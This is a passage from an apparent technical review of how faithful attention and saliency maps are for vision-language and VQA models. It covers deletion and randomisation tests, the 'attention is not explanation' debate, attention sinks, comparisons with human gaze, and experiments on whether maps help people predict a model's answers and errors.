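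The violation count gives a tiny rise in confidence the same weight as a large one, so some of the 40% may involve elements that hardly mattered. Still, raw attention did well on older deletion tests, sometimes as well as gradient-weighted attention, so a method can pass those tests and often get the direction of an element's effect wrong. In a separate experiment with text classifiers, Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common for almost every method as they added layers. Current models have dozens of layers, so violations may be more common in their maps too.

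As with maps made by altering the input, the result can depend on how researchers remove an element. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods: dropping the element from the sequence, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) shows how much the choice can matter. The researchers gave seven vision-language models some example images with captions, followed by a new image to caption. Blacking out the example images made little difference to most models' scores, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the example captions. But when the researchers removed the example images entirely and kept their captions, the score of one model, the base version of Idefics2, dropped sharply. They think the unfamiliar format probably caused the drop, because the model's training data had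 alternated images and text. Someone who ran only the second test might have concluded that Idefics2 relied on what the images showed.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold everything it has learned. If replacing the weights with random numbers leaves a map unchanged, the map can't explain what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). With weights of 3 and 1, a gradient map shows the first input as three times as important as the second, and changing the weights changes the map.

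They ran the test on whole networks, on successive layers cumulatively, and on single layers. A companion test compares the maps of a normally trained model with those of a model trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, two variants of gradient maps, did not depend on the weights or the training data. Such maps can look convincing because the photograph already contains the outline of a dog, which a simple edge detector would find without any model.

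Guided backpropagation may work better than the original test suggested. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test using images that contained more than one object and models trained to label different objects in them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random model. The test's outcome therefore depends partly on the task and the images.

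The test is useful for ruling methods out, but passing it proves very little. A program that used the model's weights to generate a meaningless speckle pattern would pass, because every change in the weights would produce a new pattern.

### Swapping in different attention weights

The best-known argument about attention maps began with text models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, which pass information along a text in both directions before a single attention layer combines the words.

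For the first part, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention and gradients had an average τ of 0.37, so the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, τ was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

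For the second part, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights were high on "waste", but they found a very different set, with a high weight on "was", that gave practically the same output. Even shuffling the original weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would be misleading.

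Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swap. A network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, and the trained network would never have produced the replacement weights. The swap was also too easy, because many combinations of weights give nearly the same result. A typical film review in the data has 179 words, and therefore 179 weights, which all feed into one number. In their view, attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another doesn't refute it.

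They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted every word equally. On one news dataset, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Attention contributes almost nothing to such a model, so swapping its weights shows nothing about attention. But on hospital records of diabetes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

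Next, they transferred attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use there. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an "adversary", a complete network that had to match the original's predictions while its attention differed as much as possible. This answered their own objection to the swap, since a real model now produced the alternative weights. The F1 scores of the simpler network were:

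| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with those it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights do contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three tasks but just as good as the BiLSTM's on anaemia. They also differed less from the original weights than those Jain and Wallace had found.

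Later attempts to train such adversaries had mixed results. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not get the method to produce different attention weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) used a different training scheme to produce misleading attention maps that people found believable.

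The original dispute involved no transformers and no models that processed images. A result that got less notice at the time may be the most relevant to vision-language models. Jain and Wallace also tested a network that processes each word separately before attention combines them, and there the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention was a better guide to importance when each word's representation did not yet include information from the other words. In a transformer, tokens exchange information at every layer, so there is good reason to expect the weaker relationship. The violations that Liu and colleagues found in LXMERT and VisualBERT are consistent with this.

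Wiegreffe and Pinter's results give some reason to treat a bright region as a clue, but it needs checking for each model and task. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes the credibility of attention as disputed. It also criticises gradient-based attributions, which can change when the input changes slightly, so these need checking too.

### Attention sinks

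In more recent models, some of the brightest spots on an attention map have almost no effect on the answer. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined models from the LLaVA, VILA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families and found that certain image tokens received high attention whatever word the model was processing. In one photograph, the same irrelevant spots were bright for both "knife" and "cup". Most such tokens lie in the background.

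Kang and colleagues called these tokens visual attention sinks, after a similar effect in language models, where punctuation marks and the marker that opens the input receive high attention. A sink token has very large values at a few fixed positions in its internal state. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are positions 1415 and 2533, where the opening marker also has very large values. They classified a token as a sink if its value at one of these positions was at least 20 times the typical size of the values in its state.

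Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from drawing on the sinks, which barely changed the model's performance. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced it significantly. Without this control, the result might only have meant that the model could spare a few tokens of any kind. They also multiplied each attention weight by the content it passes on, and found that the sinks contributed much less than other image tokens, even though they look bright on a raw map.

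Attention to sinks does have a function. When the team moved 60% of the attention on text and image sinks to other image tokens in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable responses. One likely reason is that a head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add for a particular word can keep its output small only if most of its weight is on tokens that contribute very little.

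Moving attention away from sinks only in heads that already concentrated on other parts of the image improved results slightly. On a test of identifying the objects in a picture, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.9%. Maps from these heads tended to highlight objects related to the question, although the evidence for this is a set of examples. Removing sinks from a map is therefore sensible, but the remaining regions still need a deletion test.

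### Layers and heads

A map also depends on the layer it comes from. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in PaliGemma-3B, an open model with 18 layers that turns each image into 1,024 tokens. The measurements were for attention from the last token of the input, which the model uses to predict the next word. In most layers this attention went mainly to text, and attention to the image peaked near the end, at layer 16 (counting from 0). In Qwen2-VL-2B, however, text tokens attended more to the average image token than to the average text token. A rule such as "use a late layer" may work for one model but not another.

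The size of the late rise in PaliGemma is unclear because the published values can't be right. The peak value for the image is 0.0013. If this is the total attention on the image, as the paper's formula defines it, image and text together receive less than 1% of the attention, when they should receive all of it. If it is the average over 1,024 image tokens, the image's total attention is 133%.

Text in the prompt can also change how much attention the image gets. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) tested how well models, including newer ones such as Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, match furniture-assembly diagrams to video. Adding a written description of each diagram shifted attention in Qwen3-VL-8B away from the visual inputs. Some shift is expected, since more tokens share a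 fixed total of attention. But matching accuracy also fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points across 17 open models, which suggests that the text displaced visual information.

Suppressing attention heads gives more direct evidence of what they do. Shanbhag and colleagues ranked PaliGemma's heads by their average attention to image tokens and suppressed the top ones. They then used another vision-language model, Gemma 3 12B, to judge whether the outputs were accurate.

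| Heads switched off | Accurate captions | Accurate answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 68% |
| 5 | 81% | 72% |
| 10 | 78% | 72% |
| 20 | 66% | 68% |

Shanbhag and colleagues take these results as causal evidence that removing the heads makes outputs less accurate. For captions, the 17-point drop is too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 images, the low end of the 100 to 200 that the paper's analyses generally used. For questions, accuracy instead rose by 4 points and then returned to the baseline. With 200 images per setting, the 95% confidence interval for that rise would run from about −5 to +13 points, which is compatible with no change or a modest change in either direction.

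The team also did not switch off randomly chosen heads as a control. Removing any 20 heads might damage captions, in which case the drop would not be evidence that heads with high attention to the image are special. The ranking could also include heads that have high attention to image tokens because most of their weight is on sinks, and removing those heads might affect the answer very little. Kang and colleagues excluded such heads by calculating how much of a head's attention to the image went to tokens other than sinks. Adding this filter and a random control would make the PaliGemma experiment much easier to interpret.

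### Separate maps for the image and the text

Agarwal's main argument is that researchers should stop relying on maps computed separately for each modality, or kind of input. His example is a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One map highlights areas of the lungs and another highlights "cough". These maps could look the same whether the model combined evidence from both inputs or relied only on the word, which often appears in the notes of pneumonia patients. A clinician could easily conclude that the model had combined the evidence when it had not.

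Rescaling can make an input look more influential than it is. Many displays scale each map separately so that its highest value appears at full brightness. Suppose a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.92 with the real X-ray and 0.91 with a blank one. The X-ray changes the probability by only one percentage point, yet its most influential patch of lung would appear as bright as "cough", the most influential word in the text.

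Blanking out one modality at a time, as in these invented figures, is the basis of Agarwal's proposed remedy. He would measure how much the output changes when a modality is blank (Δf) and how much the explanation for that modality changes (ΔE), and require

ΔE ≥ αΔf − β

for some constants α > 0 and β ≥ 0. If the output depends heavily on the X-ray, the explanation for the X-ray must then change substantially when the X-ray is gone. Agarwal also wants the reverse, that an explanation should hardly change when the model ignores the image. The formula doesn't ensure this. When Δf is zero, any change in the explanation satisfies it. A large enough β would also let almost any method pass, so someone would have to fix the constants in advance.

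Agarwal's paper is a position paper, and its X-ray case illustrates that such maps can mislead without measuring how often they do. His objection applies most clearly to an image map and a text map placed side by side, and less to methods that calculate joint effects, such as DIME by Lyu and colleagues. Agarwal cites DIME once among collections of single-modality analyses and later, more accurately, as a promising step towards multimodal explanation.

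### Faithful maps and human readers

Agarwal also calls for feedback from users, such as clinicians, on which explanations they find understandable and useful. Deletion and randomisation tests cannot provide this feedback. They use the numbers behind a map, which a viewer sees as colours, so two maps may rank the regions differently enough to get different scores on a deletion test and still look the same on a screen. The scores also do not measure how people interpret brightness. Gradient weighting reduced violations from 40% to 6%, but someone who assumes that a bright region is "relevant", whether for or against the answer, may not notice the difference.

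A map can pass computational tests and still be misread. The model in Ana's umbrella example names the main colour of the photograph, so a faithful map of its answer "red" would highlight the brick wall behind the green umbrella. The map would pass two tests, since covering the wall would change the answer and randomising the model's weights would change the map. Ana might realise from the map that the model goes by the dominant colour. But she might just as reasonably decide that it had mistaken the wall for the umbrella, and expect it to do better with a plainer background. If the next photograph showed a green umbrella on an empty beach, she would predict "yellow" under the first interpretation and "green" under the second.

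## Comparisons with human gaze and ratings by viewers

Papers that introduce a new kind of map often support it with evidence from people. Some compare the map with where people look during the same task. Others report which of two maps viewers prefer, or how reliable the model seems to them. Good results from either test make a map plausible, but concluding that it helps people understand the model requires further assumptions.

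### Unblurring images to answer questions

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed blurred photographs, each with a question, to about 800 workers on the online task market Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers rubbed each photograph with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed to answer the question, and the sharpened parts formed a human attention map. For one picture, people uncovered the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked which game was being played.

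The team tried three versions of the task. In the first, workers didn't know the answer and sometimes stopped too soon, for instance after finding two of three players. In the second, they saw the answer and had to sharpen just enough of the image for someone else to answer the question. In the third, they also saw the original photograph. Other people then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened images. They scored highest with images from the second version (78.7%), followed by the first (75.2%) and the third (71.2%), compared with 80.0% for the original photographs. The final dataset covers 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs.

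Maps made this way record what people consider enough evidence for an answer they already know. This differs somewhat from gaze, because someone looking for the name of a restaurant may glance at several other buildings first.

Das and colleagues compared maps by shrinking them to a 14-by-14 grid, ranking the cells and correlating the rankings. They tested the stacked attention network from the bicycle example, a 2016 network with attention at the level of words, phrases and whole questions, and a general saliency model, which predicts where people look in a photograph when they have no question to answer.

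| Map compared with human attention maps | All validation pairs | Only pairs where people avoided the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |
| General saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| 2016 network, whole-question map | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Random map | 0.000 | not reported |

The saliency model's maps correlated about twice as strongly with the human maps as those of either VQA network, even though it didn't use the question. Much of its success came from favouring the centre of the picture, where photographers tend to put things. A fixed blob in the middle had a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, also well above both networks. When the team kept only the human maps that did not correlate positively with such a blob, the saliency model lost its advantage, but the networks' correlations also fell close to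 zero. That control is harsh, since it penalises any map with some weight in the middle. Even so, a correlation of 0.25 in this dataset is weak evidence that a network used the regions people used.

### Eye tracking with newer models

Christian and colleagues recorded where 49 people looked in 200 photographs. In the social task, 27 participants picked a person in the photograph and described what that person was paying attention to. The other 22 described the scene as a whole. The models were four small captioning networks that the team trained and two large pretrained ones, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

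The team used five-fold cross-validation to choose one attention head for each large model and task. In each of five rounds, they selected a head using 160 photographs and scored it on the other 40. They then averaged the five scores. This prevents a head from scoring well just because it happened to suit the photographs used to select it, an effect the team estimated would have added at most 0.003 to any correlation. The choice of head was mostly stable across rounds. For Molmo in the social task, only three of the five rounds selected the same head, but the two best heads were nearly tied.

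Cross-validation keeps the choice of head from inflating its score, but the chosen head may still be unrepresentative of the model and may have no effect on the caption.

The scores below are percentages of a human ceiling, which is the average correlation between two participants' gaze maps. The ceiling was low (0.272 in the social task and 0.248 in the description task), so even a score of 94% is a modest correlation. The "adjusted" columns remove the influence of the centre from both the scores and the ceiling.

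| Map | Social | Social, adjusted | Description | Description, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 78% | 94% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 54% | 66% | 32% |
| Best small captioning network | 89% | 68% | 89% | 54% |
| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | −2% | 94% | −3% |
| Outlines of all people in the photograph | 98% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Molmo keeps most of its match with human gaze after the adjustment, while Qwen3.5 loses more than half of its score in the description task. The last two rows don't come from a model. Shading every person in the photograph predicts gaze in the social task better than Molmo's best head does, so a map can come close to the human ceiling without containing any information about how a model works.

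Another problem with the small network's 89% is that its attention was almost uniform, spread over the equivalent of 195 of 196 regions, while people's gaze in the two tasks covered about 18 and 26. Rank correlation doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the order of the regions. Such a map would appear to have a clear focus on a display that stretches the brightest region to full brightness.

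Attention in newer models at least changes with the task somewhat as human gaze does. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the attention of a Qwen and a Gemma model with the gaze of people searching for an object or viewing freely. When the Qwen model was given the search task, its attention maps correlated at 0.21 with searchers' gaze and 0.15 with free viewers' gaze. For Gemma, the figures were 0.15 and 0.03. These differences are statistically reliable, but the correlations are small.

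### Attention on the right region, and a wrong answer

Several studies of recent models contradict what a viewer would naturally infer from a map that closely matches human gaze: that the model has found the evidence and will answer correctly, as a person would.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which people had drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, the deeper layers gave more attention to the evidence than to the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found the same with altered pictures, such as ones showing animals with three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details but still gave wrong counts, probably because it relied more on what it had memorised about such objects than on the picture. A viewer who saw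 only the attention map would have no reason to expect the error.

The tidiness of an attention map is also a poor guide to whether the model's answer is correct. Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, measured how scattered attention was and how many clusters it formed in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL. Over 3,090 examples, these measures had correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 with correctness. The models did rely on the attended regions, as masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A more elaborate classifier trained on attention patterns found some signal about correctness in one setting, so the maps may hold a little information that a viewer is unlikely to see by eye.

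Training experiments show more directly that matching human gaze more closely need not improve accuracy. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to write out its reasoning with a point in the image for each step. One version learned from reasoning built around every place where a person had looked, and a control version learned from gaze records shuffled between examples. The first version's points matched human gaze far better (1.04 bits per fixation over a uniform guess, compared with 0.01), but average accuracy was nearly the same, at 55.9% and 55.8%. A third version, trained without any gaze data, reached 64.2%. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when the model that wrote the training examples could use gaze as a loose guide, ignoring some fixations and adding other locations. These results concern the points that the model writes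 down, not its internal attention.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, had already found something similar in older models. Training with human attention maps improved VQA accuracy on a test designed to penalise guessing from the question, but random maps improved it about as much. They concluded that the extra training signal had simply kept the models from relying too heavily on patterns in the questions.

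### What the raters were asked

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the preprint that introduced the method, contains two of the best-known crowd studies. Both tested image classifiers, not vision-language models. In the first, 43 workers saw maps made from photographs that contained two kinds of object. Each map was for one of the two, and workers were asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper variant, and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%. The question is better than one about preference because it has a correct answer, but it tests whether people can read the map, not whether they know how the classifier works.

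In the second study, on trust, the team showed 54 workers maps from two classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet, for photographs that both had labelled correctly. Workers rated which classifier seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16, the more accurate model. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the maps help people trust the better model.

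The result is interesting because the workers could not have used the predictions to tell the classifiers apart. But with only one pair of classifiers, we can't tell what they used instead. VGG-16's maps may have looked neater, in which case the workers would also have preferred a worse model with neat maps. Guided Grad-CAM also failed the original randomisation tests, which casts some doubt on its use as a guide to reliability.

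*Grad-CAM++* (2017) introduced a follow-up to Grad-CAM and had thirteen people compare the two methods' maps on 250 images, choosing the one that "best described the object". Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with about a third of cases roughly even. The paper treats these votes as a measure of trust in the model, although the question was about how well the maps described the object. Both maps explained the same classifier, so if one did inspire more trust, the difference had nothing to do with how reliable the classifier was.

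### Pointing and written justifications

*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) covers VQA and recognising activities such as mowing a lawn. The system first uses one attention map to produce an answer. A second component then takes the image, the question and the answer, makes its own attention map, and writes a sentence to justify the answer. It learned from sentences written by people.

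Three judges compared each generated sentence with one written by a person, without knowing which was which, and said whether the generated one was better, worse or equivalent. The team used 1,000 examples from each task, all with correct answers. At least two judges rated the generated sentence as equal or better in 45.1% of VQA cases and 38.2% of activity cases, compared with 40.1% and 21.4% without the second attention map. The map therefore helped the system write better sentences, but the judges did not rate the map itself.

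The team compared the maps with regions that people had outlined as the best evidence for the answer. On VQA, the second component's map had a rank correlation of 0.342 with these regions, compared with 0.221 for the map that the system used to produce its answer. On the human attention maps of Das and colleagues, the correlations were 0.396 and 0.223. The second component justifies an answer after the system has produced it, so choosing the map that better matches the human data would mean showing users a map that played no part in the answer.

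Park and colleagues also asked people to guess whether the system had answered correctly, and explanations raised their accuracy on VQA from 57.5% to 70.0%. However, people were shown the correct answer and a sentence written to justify the system's answer, so they could often infer the system's answer and compare the two. For example, if the question is whether it is cloudy and the sentence mentions a clear blue sky, the system must have answered no. No group saw the attention map alone, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

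### Faithful maps that ought to look odd

Comparisons with human gaze and ratings by viewers both favour maps that show sensible reasoning, so they penalise a faithful map of a model that reasons strangely. In Ana's example, people asked for the colour of the umbrella would look at the umbrella. A faithful map that highlights the wall would therefore score badly on gaze and probably on ratings, while the misleading display would do well on both. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against avoiding implausible explanations, and Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

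A model with a faulty strategy can also produce a map that resembles human gaze. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps showed that the classifier relied on faces and hairstyles. After they added more female doctors and male nurses to the training data, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps helped because the researchers knew that a face is a bad reason to call someone a nurse. A comparison with gaze could well have missed the problem, since people look at faces too. In the social task of Christian and colleagues, a map that shaded only the faces reached 87% of the human ceiling.

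### Cheap tests as a filter

Supporters of these measures can reply that they are easy to run and need only filter out poor displays before anyone runs a more demanding study. This reply has some merit, because once a human attention dataset exists, scoring a new map against it takes no new participants. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with the 1,374 validation pairs from Das and colleagues, and got a correlation of 0.136 for a VQA model that has no attention mechanism. Ratings can also show that a display is confusing or hard to read.

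A filter works best if it tests whether people can read the display. With guided backpropagation, people identified the object it was meant to mark only 44.44% of the time, which is a good reason to reject that display for telling two objects apart. Asking people which map they liked might have favored guided backpropagation, since Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as the more attractive of the two older methods they tested, although people read it less accurately than the other.

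Filtering maps by how closely they match human gaze is riskier, because a low score can mean either that the map is inaccurate or that the model relies on unexpected parts of the image. Developers can reduce this risk by first covering the relevant object and keeping only the images where this changes the answer. If covering a dog changes the answer but the map doesn't highlight the dog, the map has probably omitted something the model used. In Ana's photograph, covering the small umbrella would leave the answer "red" unchanged, so developers would exclude the image and not penalize the map for highlighting the wall.

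## Experiments on predicting a model's answers and failures

A prediction task tests whether a map improves people's predictions, regardless of how sensible the map looks. Three teams ran such experiments on VQA models between 2018 and 2021, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that explanations did not help, another that they helped when the model was wrong, and the third that attention maps helped only when combined with a second kind of map.

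### Feedback and explanations compared

Chandrasekaran and colleagues chose seven common questions from the VQA dataset, including "Is it raining?", "What room is this?" and "What color is the umbrella?", and collected 100 images for each. Every worker saw one question with all 100 images, 50 in a training phase and 50 in a test phase. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. The 280 workers gave 28,000 responses and earned a bonus for accuracy.

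For the simulation task, the team paired the questions with random images. An earlier study had found that about 79% of such pairings make no sense. For example, a worker might have to predict what the model would say about the colour of an umbrella in a photograph of a kitchen with no umbrella. The question has no correct answer to guide the worker's prediction. For failure prediction, the team used only images that people had originally asked the question about.

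Some workers got instant feedback in the training phase. After each prediction, they saw whether the model had been right or, in the simulation task, what it had answered. Nobody got feedback in the test phase, which produced these scores:

| Task | Simple guessing rule | No feedback in training | Feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | 58.29% (always "right") | 62.66% | 75.75% |
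| Simulation | 31.43% (the model's usual answer to that question) | 21.27% | 51.11% |

Feedback raised failure prediction by 13.09 points and simulation by 29.84 points. Part of the larger gain came from workers learning which of its 1,000 answers the model tended to use, for instance that it answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" and not with a clock time. But this accounts for only about 31% of the gain, so the other 20 points must come from learning how the model's answers vary with the image. Workers discovered, for example, that the model counts people badly and relies on the rough layout of the scene.

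The team then tested three kinds of explanation. The first was a pair of attention maps, one over the image and one over the words of the question. The second was a Grad-CAM map for the model's most confident answer. The third was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without naming them. Workers saw an explanation alongside feedback, only during training, or in the test phase without ever having had feedback. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to either task in any setting. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

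The experiment could have missed a small benefit. It had two tasks, each with at least five settings (no feedback, feedback alone, and feedback with each explanation), so groups averaged at most 28 workers. The score of a worker whose true accuracy is 75% will vary by about 6 points over 50 images by chance. A comparison of two groups of 28 therefore has a margin of error of at least ±3 points, and more when differences between workers and questions are included. The results make a benefit as large as that of feedback very unlikely, but they don't rule out one of 2 or 3 points.

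The bar chart of five confidence values also contained little information that could help workers predict the model's failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained small programs to make the same predictions. A program that used the five values scored 61.43%, hardly better than always guessing that the model was right, while one that used the confidence values for all 1,000 answers reached 81%.

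The Grad-CAM maps look more informative by the same standard. A program that combined them with the question scored 73.14%, compared with 65% for one that combined the question with general features of the image. The maps seem to contain some information about failures. People who had seen 50 maps could not extract it, but the programs had learned from two-thirds of a large dataset.

### A benefit when the model was wrong

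Alipour and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a 2017 model. Their participants worked for up to an hour and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. After every prediction, including those in the control group, they saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers. Each group had 15 people, but the number of trials varied greatly:

| Group | What people saw | Trials | Trials per person |
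|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No explanation | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | Attention map | 1,826 | 122 |
| Active attention | Attention map that people could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | Boxes around objects, a diagram of their relationships, and text | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | Map that highlighted whole objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| All | Every kind of explanation | 846 | 56 |

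Accuracy was higher in the explanation groups than in the control group, but according to the paper's text, the difference was significant only when the model's answer was wrong. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect) was below 0.0001 for wrong answers and 0.061 for right ones. This is inconsistent with a figure caption that gives an overall p-value of 0.0001, which would also be significant.

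These p-values come from chi-squared tests on individual trials. Such a test treats the 10,513 trials as if 10,513 people had each judged one question. In fact, 90 people judged about 117 each, and a person who is good at the task will be good at it in trial after trial. The usual correction divides the test statistic by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ measures how alike one person's trials are, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. With m = 117 and a modest ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 6.8. If the test compared two conditions, with and without explanations, the overall p-value would rise from 0.0001 to about 0.14. With ρ = 0.02, it would be about 0.03. The result for wrong answers may well survive, since its p-value could be far below 0.0001, but the evidence is much weaker than it looks.

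The pace of work is another possible cause. In an hour, 275 trials leave about 13 seconds each, while 56 leave more than a minute. People in the explanation groups had to study and rate the explanations before predicting, and this alone may have made them look more carefully at the photograph. But the control group had more practice, which would have helped it.

Some of the explanations also contained information that the model didn't have. The boxes, labels and descriptions in the semantic group came from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs annotated by hand. The program averaged the model's attention inside each box and displayed the five boxes with the highest averages, so the model's attention determined only which annotations appeared. If the model mistook a dog for a cat, the label would still be "dog". Such a display could help someone judge how difficult a question is, but it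 can't show what the model got wrong.

The object maps had a different problem. The team made them with an added image network that could outline whole objects, but the model still answered questions using its original network. A neat outline of a skateboard shows that the added network could separate the skateboard from the background, but the answering model may not have been able to.

Participants' ratings did not reliably show how useful the explanations were. People who rated an explanation as more helpful made better predictions when the model was right but worse ones when it was wrong. This would be expected if convincing explanations mainly lead people to predict that the model will succeed. Showing participants every kind of explanation together did not further improve their predictions, and in interviews some said there was too much to take in or that the explanations contradicted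 one another.

In active attention, participants first saw the model's attention map, made a prediction and found out whether the model was right. They then drew a new map, either to correct a wrong answer or to change a right one. The program multiplied this map into the image features, and the model answered again. In a network with a single attention layer, redrawing the map is a real experiment on the model. If the answer stays the same wherever people draw, it probably comes from the question rather than the image.

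People in this group became better at predicting the model's second answer. But their first predictions, made from the original map, were less accurate than those of the other explanation groups, even though they felt more confident about them. The researchers suggest that redrawing affects only the image features, so participants could not explore the influence of the question. People might also have learned more from several rounds of redrawing per image than from one.

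### Relevant maps for wrong answers

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested whether attention maps help people predict a model's failures in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. They built a small transformer with 4 layers of 12 attention heads each and 3,129 possible answers. Their basic attention map averaged the weights over all heads in the last layer. People saw an image and a question, with or without this map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. These predictions were right 57.18% of the time without the map and 56.87% with it.

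The team next measured each map's relevance by its rank correlation with a human attention map for the same question in Das and colleagues' dataset. The more relevant a map was, the more often people predicted that the model would be right. But the average relevance of the model's maps was almost the same when it was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31).

A viewer who predicts that the model is right when its attention map looks relevant, and wrong otherwise, can do worse than one who ignores the map. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model answers 60% of questions correctly and that its map looks relevant in 80% of cases, whether the answer is right or wrong. Out of 100 questions, the viewer would correctly predict 48 of the 60 right answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of 56%. Always predicting "right" would score 60%.

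The rule loses ground on the 20 questions where the map looks irrelevant. The viewer predicts failure for all of them, but the model gets 12 of them right. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and its maps look relevant for a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong answers, the rule's accuracy is

pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

With p = 0.6 and a = 0.8, b must fall to 0.7 before the rule scores as well as always predicting "right". With b = 0.5, it would score 68%. People's strategy can work, but only if the maps look clearly different when the model is wrong.

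Better attention maps might provide that difference, and Ray and colleagues tried two ways of getting them. They searched all 48 heads for the one whose maps differed most reliably in relevance between right and wrong answers. Its maps averaged 0.35 for right answers and 0.31 for wrong ones. They also trained a network to predict where people would look. Its maps were much more relevant, but the averages were still close, at 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. Both differences were statistically significant over thousands of questions, but a viewer who looks at one map at a time could hardly notice them.

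### Error maps

Ray and colleagues therefore added a second picture, the error map, which marks places where the model is likely to go wrong. To make one, they trained another network to compute the probability that the model's answer is wrong. This network condenses the image, the question, the model's attention weights and its scores for the possible answers into 96 numbers each, then combines them. Training needs no new labels, because the VQA dataset already contains the correct answers. Grad-CAM then highlights the parts of the image that contribute most to a prediction of failure.

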